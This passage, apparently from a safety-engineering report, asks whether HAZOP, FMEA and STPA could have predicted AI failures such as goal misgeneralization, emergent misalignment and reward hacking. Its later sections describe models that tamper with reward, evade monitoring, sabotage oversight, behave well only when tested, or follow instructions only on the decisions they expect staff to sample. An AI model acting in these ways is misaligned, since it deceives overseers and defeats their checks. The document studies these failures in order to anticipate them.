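The program counts as goal-directed if the first probability is higher on average. In a small grid, a program that walked efficiently to the goal's old position received a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A program that had memorized a route, and got lost when its starting point moved, received 0.07. Langosco and colleagues concede that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

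The definition by Shah and colleagues avoids these probabilities and covers any learning system. In the new setting, the model must be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Its behaviour must also be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal, which the model need not represent internally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) puts more weight on goals that a network does represent internally. It points out that as a network gets better at predicting the results of its actions, it will usually make fewer mistakes, but if it has learned the wrong goal, it will also get better at reaching that goal.

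An example from Shah and colleagues shows why they count a failure as goal misgeneralization only when the program remains capable. Their program had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they class as a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included those penalties. It scored much worse than random movement, which would have scored about 0 or 1.

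The distinction between goal misgeneralization and reward hacking is also unsettled. Langosco and colleagues distinguish them by how well a program scores on its training reward, which is high if the program hacks the reward and low if its goal has misgeneralized. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this distinction less clear by treating reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that delivers its reward, as a kind of goal misgeneralization. It adds that a system can have both a badly specified goal and a misgeneralized one.

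The entry "the program fails when the coin moves" gets only grade 1 because it would also be true if the character fell into the lava. A grade 2 entry must include the prediction that the program will keep its skill and use it to pursue another specific goal, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level.

### HAZOP on the coin's position

The 2018 description is a fair basis for a reconstruction because it was written without knowledge of the failure. It gives five parameters (the starting position, the coin's position, the obstacles, the time limit and the reward) and the design intent, which is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". That phrase describes two goals, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level, which coincide in every level the designers planned.

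Applying the guideword "other than" to the coin's position gives the deviation "the coin is somewhere other than the far right". This is the change that exposed the failure, and the team would have reached it within the first hour.

However, the team might not have kept this row. A HAZOP team looks for the cause of each deviation, and this one had no cause because the level generator always put the coin at the far right. An engineer could reasonably have struck the row out as impossible. The team would have kept it only if they had considered using the program outside the levels it was trained on.

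Even if the row had survived, the obvious consequences to write down would be that the program cannot find the coin, takes too long or runs out of time, which are all failures of skill. Nothing in the guideword would prompt an analyst to consider that the program might run straight past a coin in plain view.

A well-read engineer could have supplied that idea. Shah and colleagues list several image classifiers that had already made the same kind of mistake. In 2016, researchers deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies on pictures that showed every wolf in snow, and it learned to recognize snow. In 2018, others found that their skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Knowing these cases, the engineer might have written "the program may learn the position instead of the coin, because the two always go together" and recommended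 moving the coin in some levels, which would have earned grade 3.

Guidewords can produce many of the other changes that researchers have used to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. The table pairs each of five demonstrations by Langosco, Shah and their colleagues with a deviation that a HAZOP team could have formed.

| Training conditions | Deviation | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is always at the far right | Coin position other than the far right | Ran to the end of the level |
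| There are twice as many chests as keys, and only opening chests earns reward | More keys than chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Games last 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | More steps per game | Kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters |
| Each sum has two unknown values, which the model must ask for | No unknown values | Asked "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2 |
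| The partner always takes the correct route | Partner's route other than correct | Followed the partner into penalties |

HAZOP therefore does well at listing changes in conditions but less well at filling in the last column, which no guideword generates. The table also makes the method look better than it is, because the right parameters were easy to choose in hindsight. An analyst looking at the third game beforehand could have chosen the size of the grid, the number of apples or the speed of the monsters instead of the length of the game.

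Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples do not show how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice. They propose varying the features that stayed fixed in training and measuring what fraction of them cause the failure. That fraction would also estimate the precision of a HAZOP of this kind, which is the share of "other than" rows that describe a real problem.

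### Counting the goals that fit

A team that wanted to fill in the last column systematically would have to list the goals that the program might have learned. Suppose that ten features are present whenever it earns a reward. Four belong to the coin: its shape, its colour, its size and the fact that touching it ends the level. The other six belong to the place: the far right, the wall, the end of the floor, the distance from the start, the absence of further obstacles and the scenery. The program might have learned to seek any one of these, or any combination of them:

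2^10 − 1 = 1,023

Ten features have 1,023 possible combinations, excluding the empty one. Discussing each for five minutes would take about 85 hours. Each extra feature roughly doubles the work, and 20 features have 1,048,575 combinations.

These goals are not equally likely. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour proxies that are simpler to learn than the intended goal, or that the program encounters more often. A program that looks for keys, for example, gets frequent signs of progress. But these expectations do not rank the goals reliably. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape, though a team could reasonably have predicted the opposite.

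A team also could not easily have predicted how much variety the training needed. In another maze, the reward was a piece of cheese, always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around within a region near that corner and were somewhat surprised that the program kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account shows both the intended and the unintended goal are possible, but does not predict which one training will produce. They hope that a better understanding of networks' built-in tendencies will eventually make such predictions possible.

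Changing the training levels removes many candidate goals without anyone having to name them. Moving the coin around separates its four features from the six features of the place, which leaves:

2^4 − 1 = 15

The designers would only need to know that the coin was the intended goal and that its position had never varied. They would not need to have thought of the wall or the scenery.

Outside a simple game, it is harder to know which features of the training environment have never varied. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. She usually met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to book restaurants and kept doing so after she asked for video calls. "There is no pandemic" was a fixed feature of its training, but so were "there is no major world war" and "clean water is cheap", and no team would finish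 listing such features.

Even 1,023 is too low if goals can also differ in emphasis. In another example by Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns a traveller's flight preferences from her past choices. It gives each of three features a weight, which is positive if she prefers more of that feature.

| | Cost | Number of stops | Night flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her real preferences | −1 | −5 | −3 |
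| What the assistant learned | 1 | −5 | 2 |

Both rows fit every choice in the training examples, because she always chose non-stop flights and the strong dislike of stops was enough to determine each choice. Yet the assistant later books an expensive night flight. Even with only three features, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples.

### FMEA and STPA on CoinRun

A component FMEA misses this failure because the coin, the reward counter and the level generator all worked as designed. It missed the circling boat for the same reason. A functional FMEA could include the training levels as a part with the function "teach the program to seek the coin". An analyst could then enter "the levels do not distinguish seeking the coin from running right".

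In an STPA, the main hazard would be (H-1) the measured score misrepresents how the program behaves on levels unlike those in training. The reward is specified correctly, so the unsafe control action is the researchers' decision to rely on the program when the coin is not at the end of the level. The analysts then have to explain why competent researchers would do that. On the control diagram, the score is the researchers' only feedback, and it is the same whether the program seeks the coin or the end of the level. This scenario is useful because it shows that the researchers lack a measurement that distinguishes the two goals.

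STPA is less useful for analyzing the network itself. When the controller is a person or an ordinary program, an analyst can examine its model of the system and its rule for choosing actions. The network's model and rule aren't written down anywhere, and the experiment with the permeable wall showed that its components may not even be consistent with each other.

| Method | Reconstructed entry | Grade |
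|---|---|---|
| Component FMEA | The reward counter misses a collected coin | 0 |
| Functional FMEA | The levels do not distinguish the coin from the right-hand end | 2 |
| HAZOP | The coin is elsewhere and the program cannot find it | 1 |
| HAZOP, with knowledge of the snow and ruler cases | The coin is elsewhere and the program runs to the end; vary its position in training | 3 |
| STPA | The network steers the character away from the coin | 1 |
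| STPA | Researchers trust a score that is the same for both goals | 2 |

The entries graded 2 and 3 all depend on the analyst having already thought of reaching the right-hand end as a rival goal. That is easy to do in hindsight, so grade 1 is the safer estimate for an ordinary team. Such a team might still have recommended a test with the coin moved, expecting the program to get lost, and discovered the real failure that way.

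### Six thousand examples of insecure code

An analyst has less to work with for emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the original experiments and several later ones.

"Emergent Misalignment" describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that had a security hole and no comment or explanation. As the researchers expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, whereas the original had rarely done so.

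They then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. A second copy of GPT-4o judged the answers for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

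Three comparison models helped to narrow down the cause.

| Fine-tuning data | Possible cause tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of tasks, with secure code | Fine-tuning on code of any kind | No similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, with users who asked for it, for instance for teaching | The code itself | No similar misalignment |
| Harmful requests that the model obeys | A general weakening of safety training | The model obeys harmful requests, but without the same broad misalignment |

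The second comparison is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues infer that the model's behavior depends on the apparent intention behind the answers. A referee for the journal preferred a simpler explanation, that an explicitly harmless request gives the model a strong cue to behave normally.

The effect also occurs with data other than code. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, producing 14,927 sequences that often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They removed the instruction before fine-tuning a model on the sequences. The model gave misaligned answers, mainly when the questions had a similar format to the training data. Sequences generated without the evil instruction had almost no such effect.

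### The dispute over the questions

The 20% figure comes from questions the researchers selected. They also tested the models on 48 pre-registered questions, meaning questions fixed in advance, and the rates were much lower. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee notes that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most about 3% of these questions. For GPT-4o, a reader commenting online on a later study put the rate at 5.7%, barely above the 5.2% for the model trained to obey harmful requests.

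Betley and colleagues replied that they mainly claimed the effect exists, and that the exact rate matters little because it varies with the model and the question. They also pointed to a much higher rate for GPT-4.1 on the pre-registered questions, and to differences on two outside benchmarks of ethics and truthfulness. Their reply supports the claim that the effect exists, but the 20% rate is still a poor guide to how the model would behave with ordinary users.

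The lower rate matters to anyone hoping to catch the failure by testing. If 3% of answers are misaligned, the chance that a tester who asks 20 questions sees none is:

0.97^20 ≈ 54%

At a rate of 20%, the chance would be about 1%. A few conversations with the fine-tuned model would therefore probably have shown the failure on the selected questions, but might well not have shown it on the others.

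Later experiments produced stronger effects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The resulting Qwen models gave misaligned answers to the eight selected questions 18% to 39% of the time, compared with 6% for a Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code. The insecure-code model also gave incoherent answers a third of the time, while the new models almost never did. For the model trained on sports advice, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport.

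The same commenter objected that these experiments made the task easier, because going from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice is a smaller step than going from insecure code to either. The commenter took the weak results for code as evidence that misalignment does not easily spread from one subject to another. The researchers answered that a model has generalized quite far if it learned to recommend the wrong vitamin and then tells users to start a pyramid scheme. The two sides largely disagree about how far misalignment must spread to count as broad. A developer would want to know about either kind of generalization before releasing a model.

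### Hazard analysis of the training data

Suppose a team had analysed the fine-tuning in late 2024, before anyone had published the result. Any developer of a chat model would have listed harmful advice to users among the losses, so including it doesn't rely on hindsight. The team would have worried that the data might contain insecure code by accident.

| Part and function | Reconstructed failure mode | Effect |
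|---|---|---|
| Examples: show how to write code | Contain security holes | Model writes insecure code |
| Examples: cover the users' needs | Cover too few kinds of task | Model does badly on the rest |
| Fine-tuning: adjust the network | Runs for too long | Model loses general ability |
| Tests: measure the quality of code | Ignore security | Nobody notices the holes |

The first row correctly predicts what happened more than 80% of the time in the experiment. No row mentions advice on other subjects or AI ruling over humans, so this FMEA gets a grade of 0 for emergent misalignment.

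A HAZOP team would have had a better prompt. Applying the guideword "as well as" to "what the model learns" gives "the model learns something as well as insecure code". This fits emergent misalignment, but the team would still have had to identify what else the model learns. Its members might have suggested careless advice about passwords, insecure programs in other languages, or a habit of answering every question with code. The last of these did happen to some extent, but none of them is emergent misalignment.

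The best-informed guess would have come from research on safety training, which had already shown that fine-tuning could make a model obey harmful requests it had previously refused, even if the developer did not intend this. A team that knew this work could have written "the model loses its refusals as well". But Betley and colleagues found that the models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, so the entry would have led the team to run a test that the model would probably have passed. A vaguer entry, "the model becomes less safe in other ways", earns grade 1.

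In CoinRun, an engineer could at least have seen the competing goals on the screen. The 6,000 coding examples contained nothing about enslaving humans or self-harm, and the researchers had even filtered out references to security. An engineer could have read every example without finding an additional behavior to list under the guide word "as well as".

STPA again directs analysts to what the developers know. The unsafe control action would be "the developer releases the fine-tuned model after testing only its code". This earns grade 1 because the analysts could not have said what other tests would find. However, management of change would require repeating every safety test after any fine-tuning, which might have caught the problem without anyone understanding it.

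One of the journal's referees argued that the result should not have been surprising, because goal misgeneralization and earlier work on refusal together readily explained it. The earlier work had found that a single direction in a network's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. Betley and colleagues disagreed, replying that refusal concerns harmful requests, whereas their model gave harmful answers to harmless ones. They also said the model did not appear to have a goal, since it behaved much the same whether a prompt offered points or deducted them.

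The referee also made this argument after seeing the result, and Fischhoff's work with students showed that outcomes look more predictable in hindsight than they were. Another referee called the jump from insecure code to misanthropy very surprising, and experts the team surveyed before publication had not expected it either.

### Explanations offered since

Researchers have since proposed several explanations, some of which could now fill the blank.

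Most of the evidence concerns patterns in the network's internal activity. Betley and colleagues describe a study that identified a "toxic persona" pattern. Training on insecure code strengthens this pattern, which then also becomes active on unrelated questions. Other researchers found that adding such patterns to a network's activity raises the rate of misaligned answers, and subtracting them lowers it. On this account, a model has already learned from human writing what malicious characters are like, and training on insecure code pushes it towards such a character.

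*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes one explanation for why the model does not just learn to write bad code and stay otherwise unchanged. Researchers can train a model to misbehave on a single subject if they penalize it for changing elsewhere. Without the penalty, general misbehaviour fits the training examples better and is more robust to small changes in the network. Another study found that the fine-tuned models were more likely to judge the test questions themselves misaligned, so they may be reading harmful intent into harmless questions.

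Afonin and colleagues showed that emergent misalignment does not require training. They put 16 examples of bad advice in the prompt and then asked 48 test questions, excluding any on the subject of the examples. The rate of misaligned answers varied between models and reached 21% for Gemini 3 Pro. It reached 24% when the examples were merely common misconceptions, such as that the colour red angers bulls. By contrast, Betley and colleagues had found no effect in GPT-4o even with 256 examples of insecure code in the prompt.

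Afonin and colleagues suggest that their results come from a conflict between two habits that models learn in training: giving safe answers and continuing the pattern in the prompt. If so, telling a model which to prioritize should change the rate. For Gemini 3 Pro, an instruction to prioritize safety lowered the rate from 24.2% to 1.2%, and an instruction to prioritize the context raised it to 41.2%. Grok 4's results only partly fit the prediction. Its rate fell from 7.7% to 4.1% with the first instruction but barely changed with the second, at 7.3%.

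A team working today could write "training on harmful answers in one subject may strengthen a harmful persona in all subjects" and attach a test, which would earn grade 3. The team would still have trouble rating how likely the hazard is. Betley and colleagues report that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure to produce the effect, but in their replies to the referees they give a threshold of only 25% for medical advice. None of the explanations predicted that difference.

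### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can also cause emergent misalignment. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training became misaligned in other ways. This setup is closer to normal practice than fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code, since developers often train models on programming tasks they can cheat on.

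In a hazard analysis, the finding adds a second effect to an existing row. An FMEA team in 2024 could easily have listed "the model passes the tests without solving the problem," given "faulty code" as the effect, and rated the severity on that basis. If cheating also makes the model deceptive, the team would have missed the most serious effect of reward hacking, and its severity rating and risk priority number would be too low.

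It is unclear how far the misalignment spreads. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI researchers in which training on reward hacking increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not produce broad misalignment. Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model trained on 80 real training environments that the company knew were hackable. In simulations, this model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it remained aligned in tests without a clear grader. This pattern looks more like the pursuit of reward than a toxic persona, which puts it closer to goal misgeneralization than to Betley's insecure-code model. A hazard list may therefore need different entries for two models that start from the same kind of cheating.

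Predicting which safeguards will work is just as hard. Inoculation prompting gives the model permission to cheat, much as the users in Betley's second comparison asked for the insecure code. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could convey the same message, by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers. The documents did not protect the model from emergent misalignment. A team that wrote "teach the model that hacking is acceptable" in the safeguard column would have had little reason to expect the method of teaching to matter so much.

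### Faults in the loop and faults in the network

The table compares the two failures with the two from the feedback loop. The grades are for a competent team of the period using HAZOP, functional FMEA or STPA without special knowledge of the failure.

| Failure | What the team could inspect beforehand | What it could not see | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling boat | The rule for awarding points | The exact exploit | 2 |
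| Sycophantic GPT-4o | The new reward signal and the release tests | The combined effect of the changes | 2, or 3 with an added test |
| CoinRun | The features that never varied in training | Which of them the program would learn | 1 |
| Insecure code | The examples | What else the model would learn from them | 0 or 1 |

Before training the boat (first row), an engineer could have compared the points it would earn from circling and from racing. In CoinRun (third row), a program that seeks the coin and a program that runs right both earn a reward of 10 whenever they complete a training level. An engineer therefore couldn't have predicted from the reward which program training would produce, because that depends on tendencies of the network that do not appear on any diagram.

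In the insecure-code case, the team would not even have had a second behaviour for such a comparison. When a referee asked for defences, Betley and colleagues listed some that others had since found, such as mixing in harmless examples, and added that nobody can apply them without first knowing that the phenomenon exists.

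## Hazard analyses of AI systems that were really carried out

The grades in the last two sections are based on entries that a team might have written. Between 2019 and 2025, several teams published real hazard analyses of AI systems, or lists of failure modes for them. Where a list was published before a failure became known, it is better evidence than a reconstruction, because nobody could have fitted it to that failure.

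Listing a failure often did not mean predicting it, because all of the four failures except emergent misalignment were already known when most of these analyses appeared. A team that listed reward hacking in 2023, for example, may simply have read about it. For the three older failures, it is more useful to ask whether the method led the analysts to an entry or whether they already knew about the failure.

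### Analyses of the finished system

Most published analyses treat the trained network as a finished part. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, such as self-driving cars, autonomous ships and robots that work alongside people. By the survey's classification, only two modelled both how developers built the system and how it ran. The analysts in the other 29 could still list a wrong command from the network, but their diagrams had no place for the choice of reward or training data.

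Three of the same researchers had already tried to extend HAZOP to development. At a 2022 workshop, Qi, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presented a method called HILLS. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and parks in it. An object detector, which is a neural network, locates things in the camera images, and the vehicle uses the results to plan its path. HILLS covers the whole vehicle, the development of the detector and the detector's internal layers. The team divided all this into 11 nodes and added five guidewords for machine learning: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". These are some of the published rows, slightly reworded:

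| Node | Deviation | Hazard or threat | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transmission | No action | Erratic trajectory | No data from the sensor |
| Labelling of images | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | Labeller's mistake |
| Data collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | Contaminated input data |
| Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Wrong outputs | Wrong training settings |

None of the published rows describes any of the four failures. The closest is "wrong outputs", which gets grade 1 for goal misgeneralization. A detector would give wrong outputs if it had learned to recognize the seabed around the dock instead of the dock, but it would also do so if its settings were badly chosen.

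The scope of the analysis partly explains what it missed. The underwater project also used reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's motion, but Qi and colleagues left that component out of the paper for lack of space, so their example contains no reward to exploit.

The guidewords are another part of the explanation, because "wrong label" and "wrong setting" prompt a team to look for developers' mistakes, whereas goal misgeneralization can occur even when every label and setting is right. In the reconstructions, the most useful prompts were "other than", applied to the coin's position, and "as well as", applied to what the model learns, but neither appears in the published rows.

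### A reward function on the control diagram

After their survey, Qi and colleagues proposed an extension of STPA called DeepSTPA. It adds the stages of development and the layers inside the network to the control diagram. They tried it on an emergency braking system that had learned when to brake through reinforcement learning. The losses in their analysis were damage to the car, damage to its surroundings and injury to people.

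Because the diagram now included the developers as controllers, their decisions counted as control actions that could be unsafe. The first unsafe action listed is "Incomplete reward function design", in which a developer might neglect a secondary goal, so that the trained model performs poorly and sends the wrong braking signals.

That is close to specification gaming, but the symptom is wrong. A network that games its reward performs very well by the developers' measure. If the reward penalizes only collisions, a car that brakes at every shadow or never leaves the kerb would earn a perfect score. An entry describing that car would have earned grade 2, because an engineer reading it would have known to distrust a high score. The published entry earns grade 1 because an engineer who reads "poor performance" would look for a low score.

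The method probably generated this entry. DeepSTPA subdivides the second type of unsafe control action, a command that is hazardous when given, into "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", four of the five new guidewords from HILLS. Applying "incomplete" to "reward function design" produces the entry almost mechanically, and nothing in its wording suggests the literature on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. But the method did not supply the consequence, and the analysts filled in an ordinary engineering fault.

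The list also includes inadequate generalization as a possible cause of wrong braking decisions. This entry gets grade 1 for goal misgeneralization because it describes a loss of skill. The recommended remedy is more varied training data, which is roughly what fixed CoinRun. A team following this advice might therefore have prevented a failure it had not described.

Qi and colleagues also suggest adding shaping rewards, like the points for targets in the boat race, to help a network that rarely receives any reward. The safety requirement does not limit these to potential-based rewards, so a team that followed it literally could introduce specification gaming while trying to remove a different hazard.

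Qi and colleagues write that the original STPA cannot identify an incomplete reward because it does not model development. This seems too strong, since two of the papers they surveyed did model development. An analyst can put anyone who gives commands on an STPA diagram, as with the site manager above the tank. Qi and colleagues compared STPA with DeepSTPA by rating both on six attributes themselves. They judged that DeepSTPA identifies hazards "comprehensively" and STPA only "partially", but they did not check either method's list of hazards against failures that occurred.

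### The steps around an image generator

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the effort involved. Researchers at McGill University and Google applied both FMEA and STPA to three stages of a product based on a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or manage such models. The lead author then spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, and three co-authors commented on drafts.

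| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The 94 entries took 60 to 72 hours, or about 40 minutes each, which is eight times the five minutes assumed earlier for a HAZOP row. Rismani and colleagues describe the lists as illustrative and incomplete.

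The entry on the language filter, which removed text that was not in English during data preparation, is a good example of what a method can generate. For each step, the analysts considered whether it might fail completely, work only partly, do too much or do something unintended. They found that the filter might also remove new English words, or words used mainly by particular social groups, which would make the model less able to draw what those groups ask for. They knew of no earlier discussion of this problem. An engineer could check for it in an afternoon by running a list of recent slang through the filter.

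The STPA also found this problem, as well as problems between people. For example, the ethics team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use.

None of the entries the study discusses is a clear case of any of the four failures, although one comes fairly close. In that entry, a filter on users' prompts may reject harmless requests because it blocks combinations of words that merely correlate with harmful content. The image classifier that learned to recognize snow instead of wolves failed in much the same way. On a generous reading, the entry earns grade 2 for goal misgeneralization, but grade 1 is safer because the analysts were describing an overcautious filter and did not predict what else a trained system might learn to pursue.

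The entries may have drawn on outside knowledge. Rismani and colleagues write that they followed the FMEA procedure strictly and did not take failure modes from the literature. But a researcher had presented a taxonomy of social harms to the artists, and the workshops supplied material for the analyses. The language-filter entry still looks like a product of the method, because the researchers knew of no one who had published it.

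The misses occurred because the analysts left the model's architecture and evaluation out of scope. They had more public information about the other stages and found it difficult to divide an image generator into components or draw one as a control structure.

### Sepsis alerts and insulin doses

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) marks the same lead author's return to STPA a year later. It covers three systems: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning program that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and the use of image generators for film storyboards. For the insulin program, the lead author met two reinforcement learning researchers every month. For sepsis, she had a meeting with the developer but worked mainly from a published study of the project. The team drew three control diagrams for each system, nine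 in all.

The sepsis analysis may contain the best entry by any of these teams without a background in alignment. The model is supposed to raise an alarm before a doctor suspects an infection, but the developers might train it on clinical variables that already contain information about the doctor's suspicions. Such a model could score well on old records by reproducing those suspicions, then fail on the ward, where it has to raise the alarm before doctors suspect anything. It would have satisfied the stated objective without doing what its designers wanted.

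That earns grade 2 for specification gaming, although Rismani and colleagues classify the entry only as a poor design decision. STPA prompted them to ask how the choice of variables could be unsafe. They probably identified the particular variable from knowledge of the project. Statisticians have long known this kind of mistake as leakage. As with the tank's pressure sensor, the method depended on somebody who knew how the measurement worked.

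The insulin analysis could have included an entry on reward hacking, because the analysts treated the learning program as a controller and its reward as part of the rule it uses to choose doses. Yet their example of an unsafe control action is a pump that fails to release enough insulin, which a component FMEA would also have revealed.

Rismani and colleagues deliberately used outside sources to identify losses and hazards. They found existing taxonomies of harm, regulations and consultation with affected people more suitable than starting from scratch, and concluded that analysts need to draw on existing literature when they list hazards for AI. This is sensible advice for a working team. It helps analysts list published failures sooner, but gives them little help with failures that nobody has published.

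### Entries from alignment research

All three documents that directly mention reward hacking or misalignment show signs of outside knowledge. The earliest is *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which Microsoft published in 2019 with researchers at Harvard. It lists 17 failure modes, of which 11 are deliberate attacks and six are unintended. The unintended ones include reward hacking and distributional shift, in which a system encounters conditions unlike those it was tested in.

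Microsoft's list is a survey of published research, not the result of working through a design with guidewords. It takes an example of harmful side effects from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning. Its entry for reward hacking describes a mismatch between the stated reward and the true one. Nearly every reward has such a mismatch, so the entry earns only grade 1 even though it names reward hacking.

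*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), by Mark Chen and colleagues, included a hazard analysis of Codex, OpenAI's language model for writing code. The analysis covered overreliance, bias, security, effects on jobs and misalignment. Codex had learned to continue code the way its training data would, so if a user's program contained subtle bugs, it tended to write worse code than it was capable of. It did so even when the prompt also asked for correct code, and the gap in quality was wider in larger models.

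This is specification gaming under the definition used here, because the model satisfies its training objective of predicting the text but fails to do what the user wants. The entry gets grade 3 because it includes a test, in which the researchers compared the code that Codex wrote after buggy examples with the code it wrote after correct ones. They had already observed the behaviour, so the entry is more a measurement of a known hazard than a forecast.

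Chen and colleagues also warned that a more capable misaligned model, trained on users' approval, might write code that looks good on careful inspection but does something harmful. User approval is the same proxy that contributed to sycophancy in GPT-4o almost four years later. Their warning covers the mechanism but concerns deceptive code rather than flattery, so grade 2 for sycophancy seems fair. It is also the clearest case here of an entry that predates systematic measurements of the failure. OpenAI nevertheless did not carry the entry through to its 2025 release evaluations for GPT-4o, which included no sycophancy test.

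The team is the most likely source of these entries. It included Dario Amodei, who had co-written both the boat-race post and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Jan Leike, an alignment specialist. Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues described the underlying framework in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). The framework included misalignment alongside other hazards, but the paper's abstract lists alignment problems among the known limitations of such models, which suggests that misalignment was an input to the analysis.

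The third document, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, presents an STPA-based framework for finding ways people could lose control of an AI system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues published it in December 2025, when all four failures were public. They write that the framework does not attempt to address alignment, and they consider only the operating phase, after design and training.

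Alignment appears on the list all the same. In STPA, an analyst has to ask how a controller's picture of the process could be wrong. Here the controller is the human staff and the process includes the AI. Barrett and colleagues give six answers, and these three come straight from alignment research:

- The staff believe that the developers trained the AI to do X, but the reward was for something slightly different, and no test distinguishes the two.
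- The staff believe that the AI pursues X, but during training it became a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system with an objective of its own, and the evaluations did not reveal this.
- The AI recognizes when people are testing it and behaves well only then.

The first is grade 2 for specification gaming, and the second is grade 2 for goal misgeneralization. No guideword would have produced the term "mesa-optimizer". The team also had help from the field, since its original research question came from Richard Mallah of the Centre for AI Risk Management and Alignment.

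An alignment researcher might have written only that the AI has the wrong goal. STPA added that the staff do not know this, because their tests give the same result whether the goal is right or wrong, and that is a gap somebody can close. This closely matches the entry in the CoinRun reconstruction about researchers who trust a score that is the same for both goals.

Barrett and colleagues tried the framework on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chat messages. In one scenario, the agent's design rewards it for flagging conversations that contain certain terms, so it ignores the request to explain its reasoning. In another, the agent works out which of its decisions the staff will sample and follows instructions only for those. In a third, the agent reads misinformation, decides that a certain group is harmless, and hides the group's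 messages. An agency could test for the second problem by changing its sampling method without notice. The third is hard to assess because the system does not exist and nobody can estimate how likely such an agent is.

The scenarios do not include sycophancy, although an agent that tells its supervisors what they want to hear would easily fit the framework. They do not name emergent misalignment either. The nearest entry is that staff are unaware of "emergent behaviors following distribution shift", which gets grade 1. The emergent misalignment finding was ten months old by then, so a hazard analysis can omit a failure that is already in the literature.

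### Scope and prior knowledge

The table gives the best entry in each analysis. A dash marks a failure that hardly applies to the system, such as flattery by an underwater vehicle.

| Analysis | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralization | Sycophancy | Emergent misalignment | Probable source of the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's list (2019) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Published research |
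| Codex (2021) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Alignment specialists and an experiment |
| Underwater vehicle, HILLS (2022) | 0 | 1 | – | – | Guidewords |
| Text-to-image product (2023) | 1 | 1 | – | – | FMEA prompts |
| Emergency braking, DeepSTPA (2023) | 1 | 1 | – | – | Guidewords added to STPA |
| Sepsis, insulin and storyboards (2024) | 2 | 1 | – | – | Knowledge of the project |
| Loss-of-control framework (2025) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Alignment literature |

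Many of the grades of 1 are generous. The Codex analysis gets a 1 for emergent misalignment only because its general warning about misaligned models would cover almost anything such a model did. Nobody has compared these lists with later incidents the way the hospital researchers did with theirs. The seven analyses come from only five groups, since two have the same lead author at Liverpool and another two have the same lead author at McGill.

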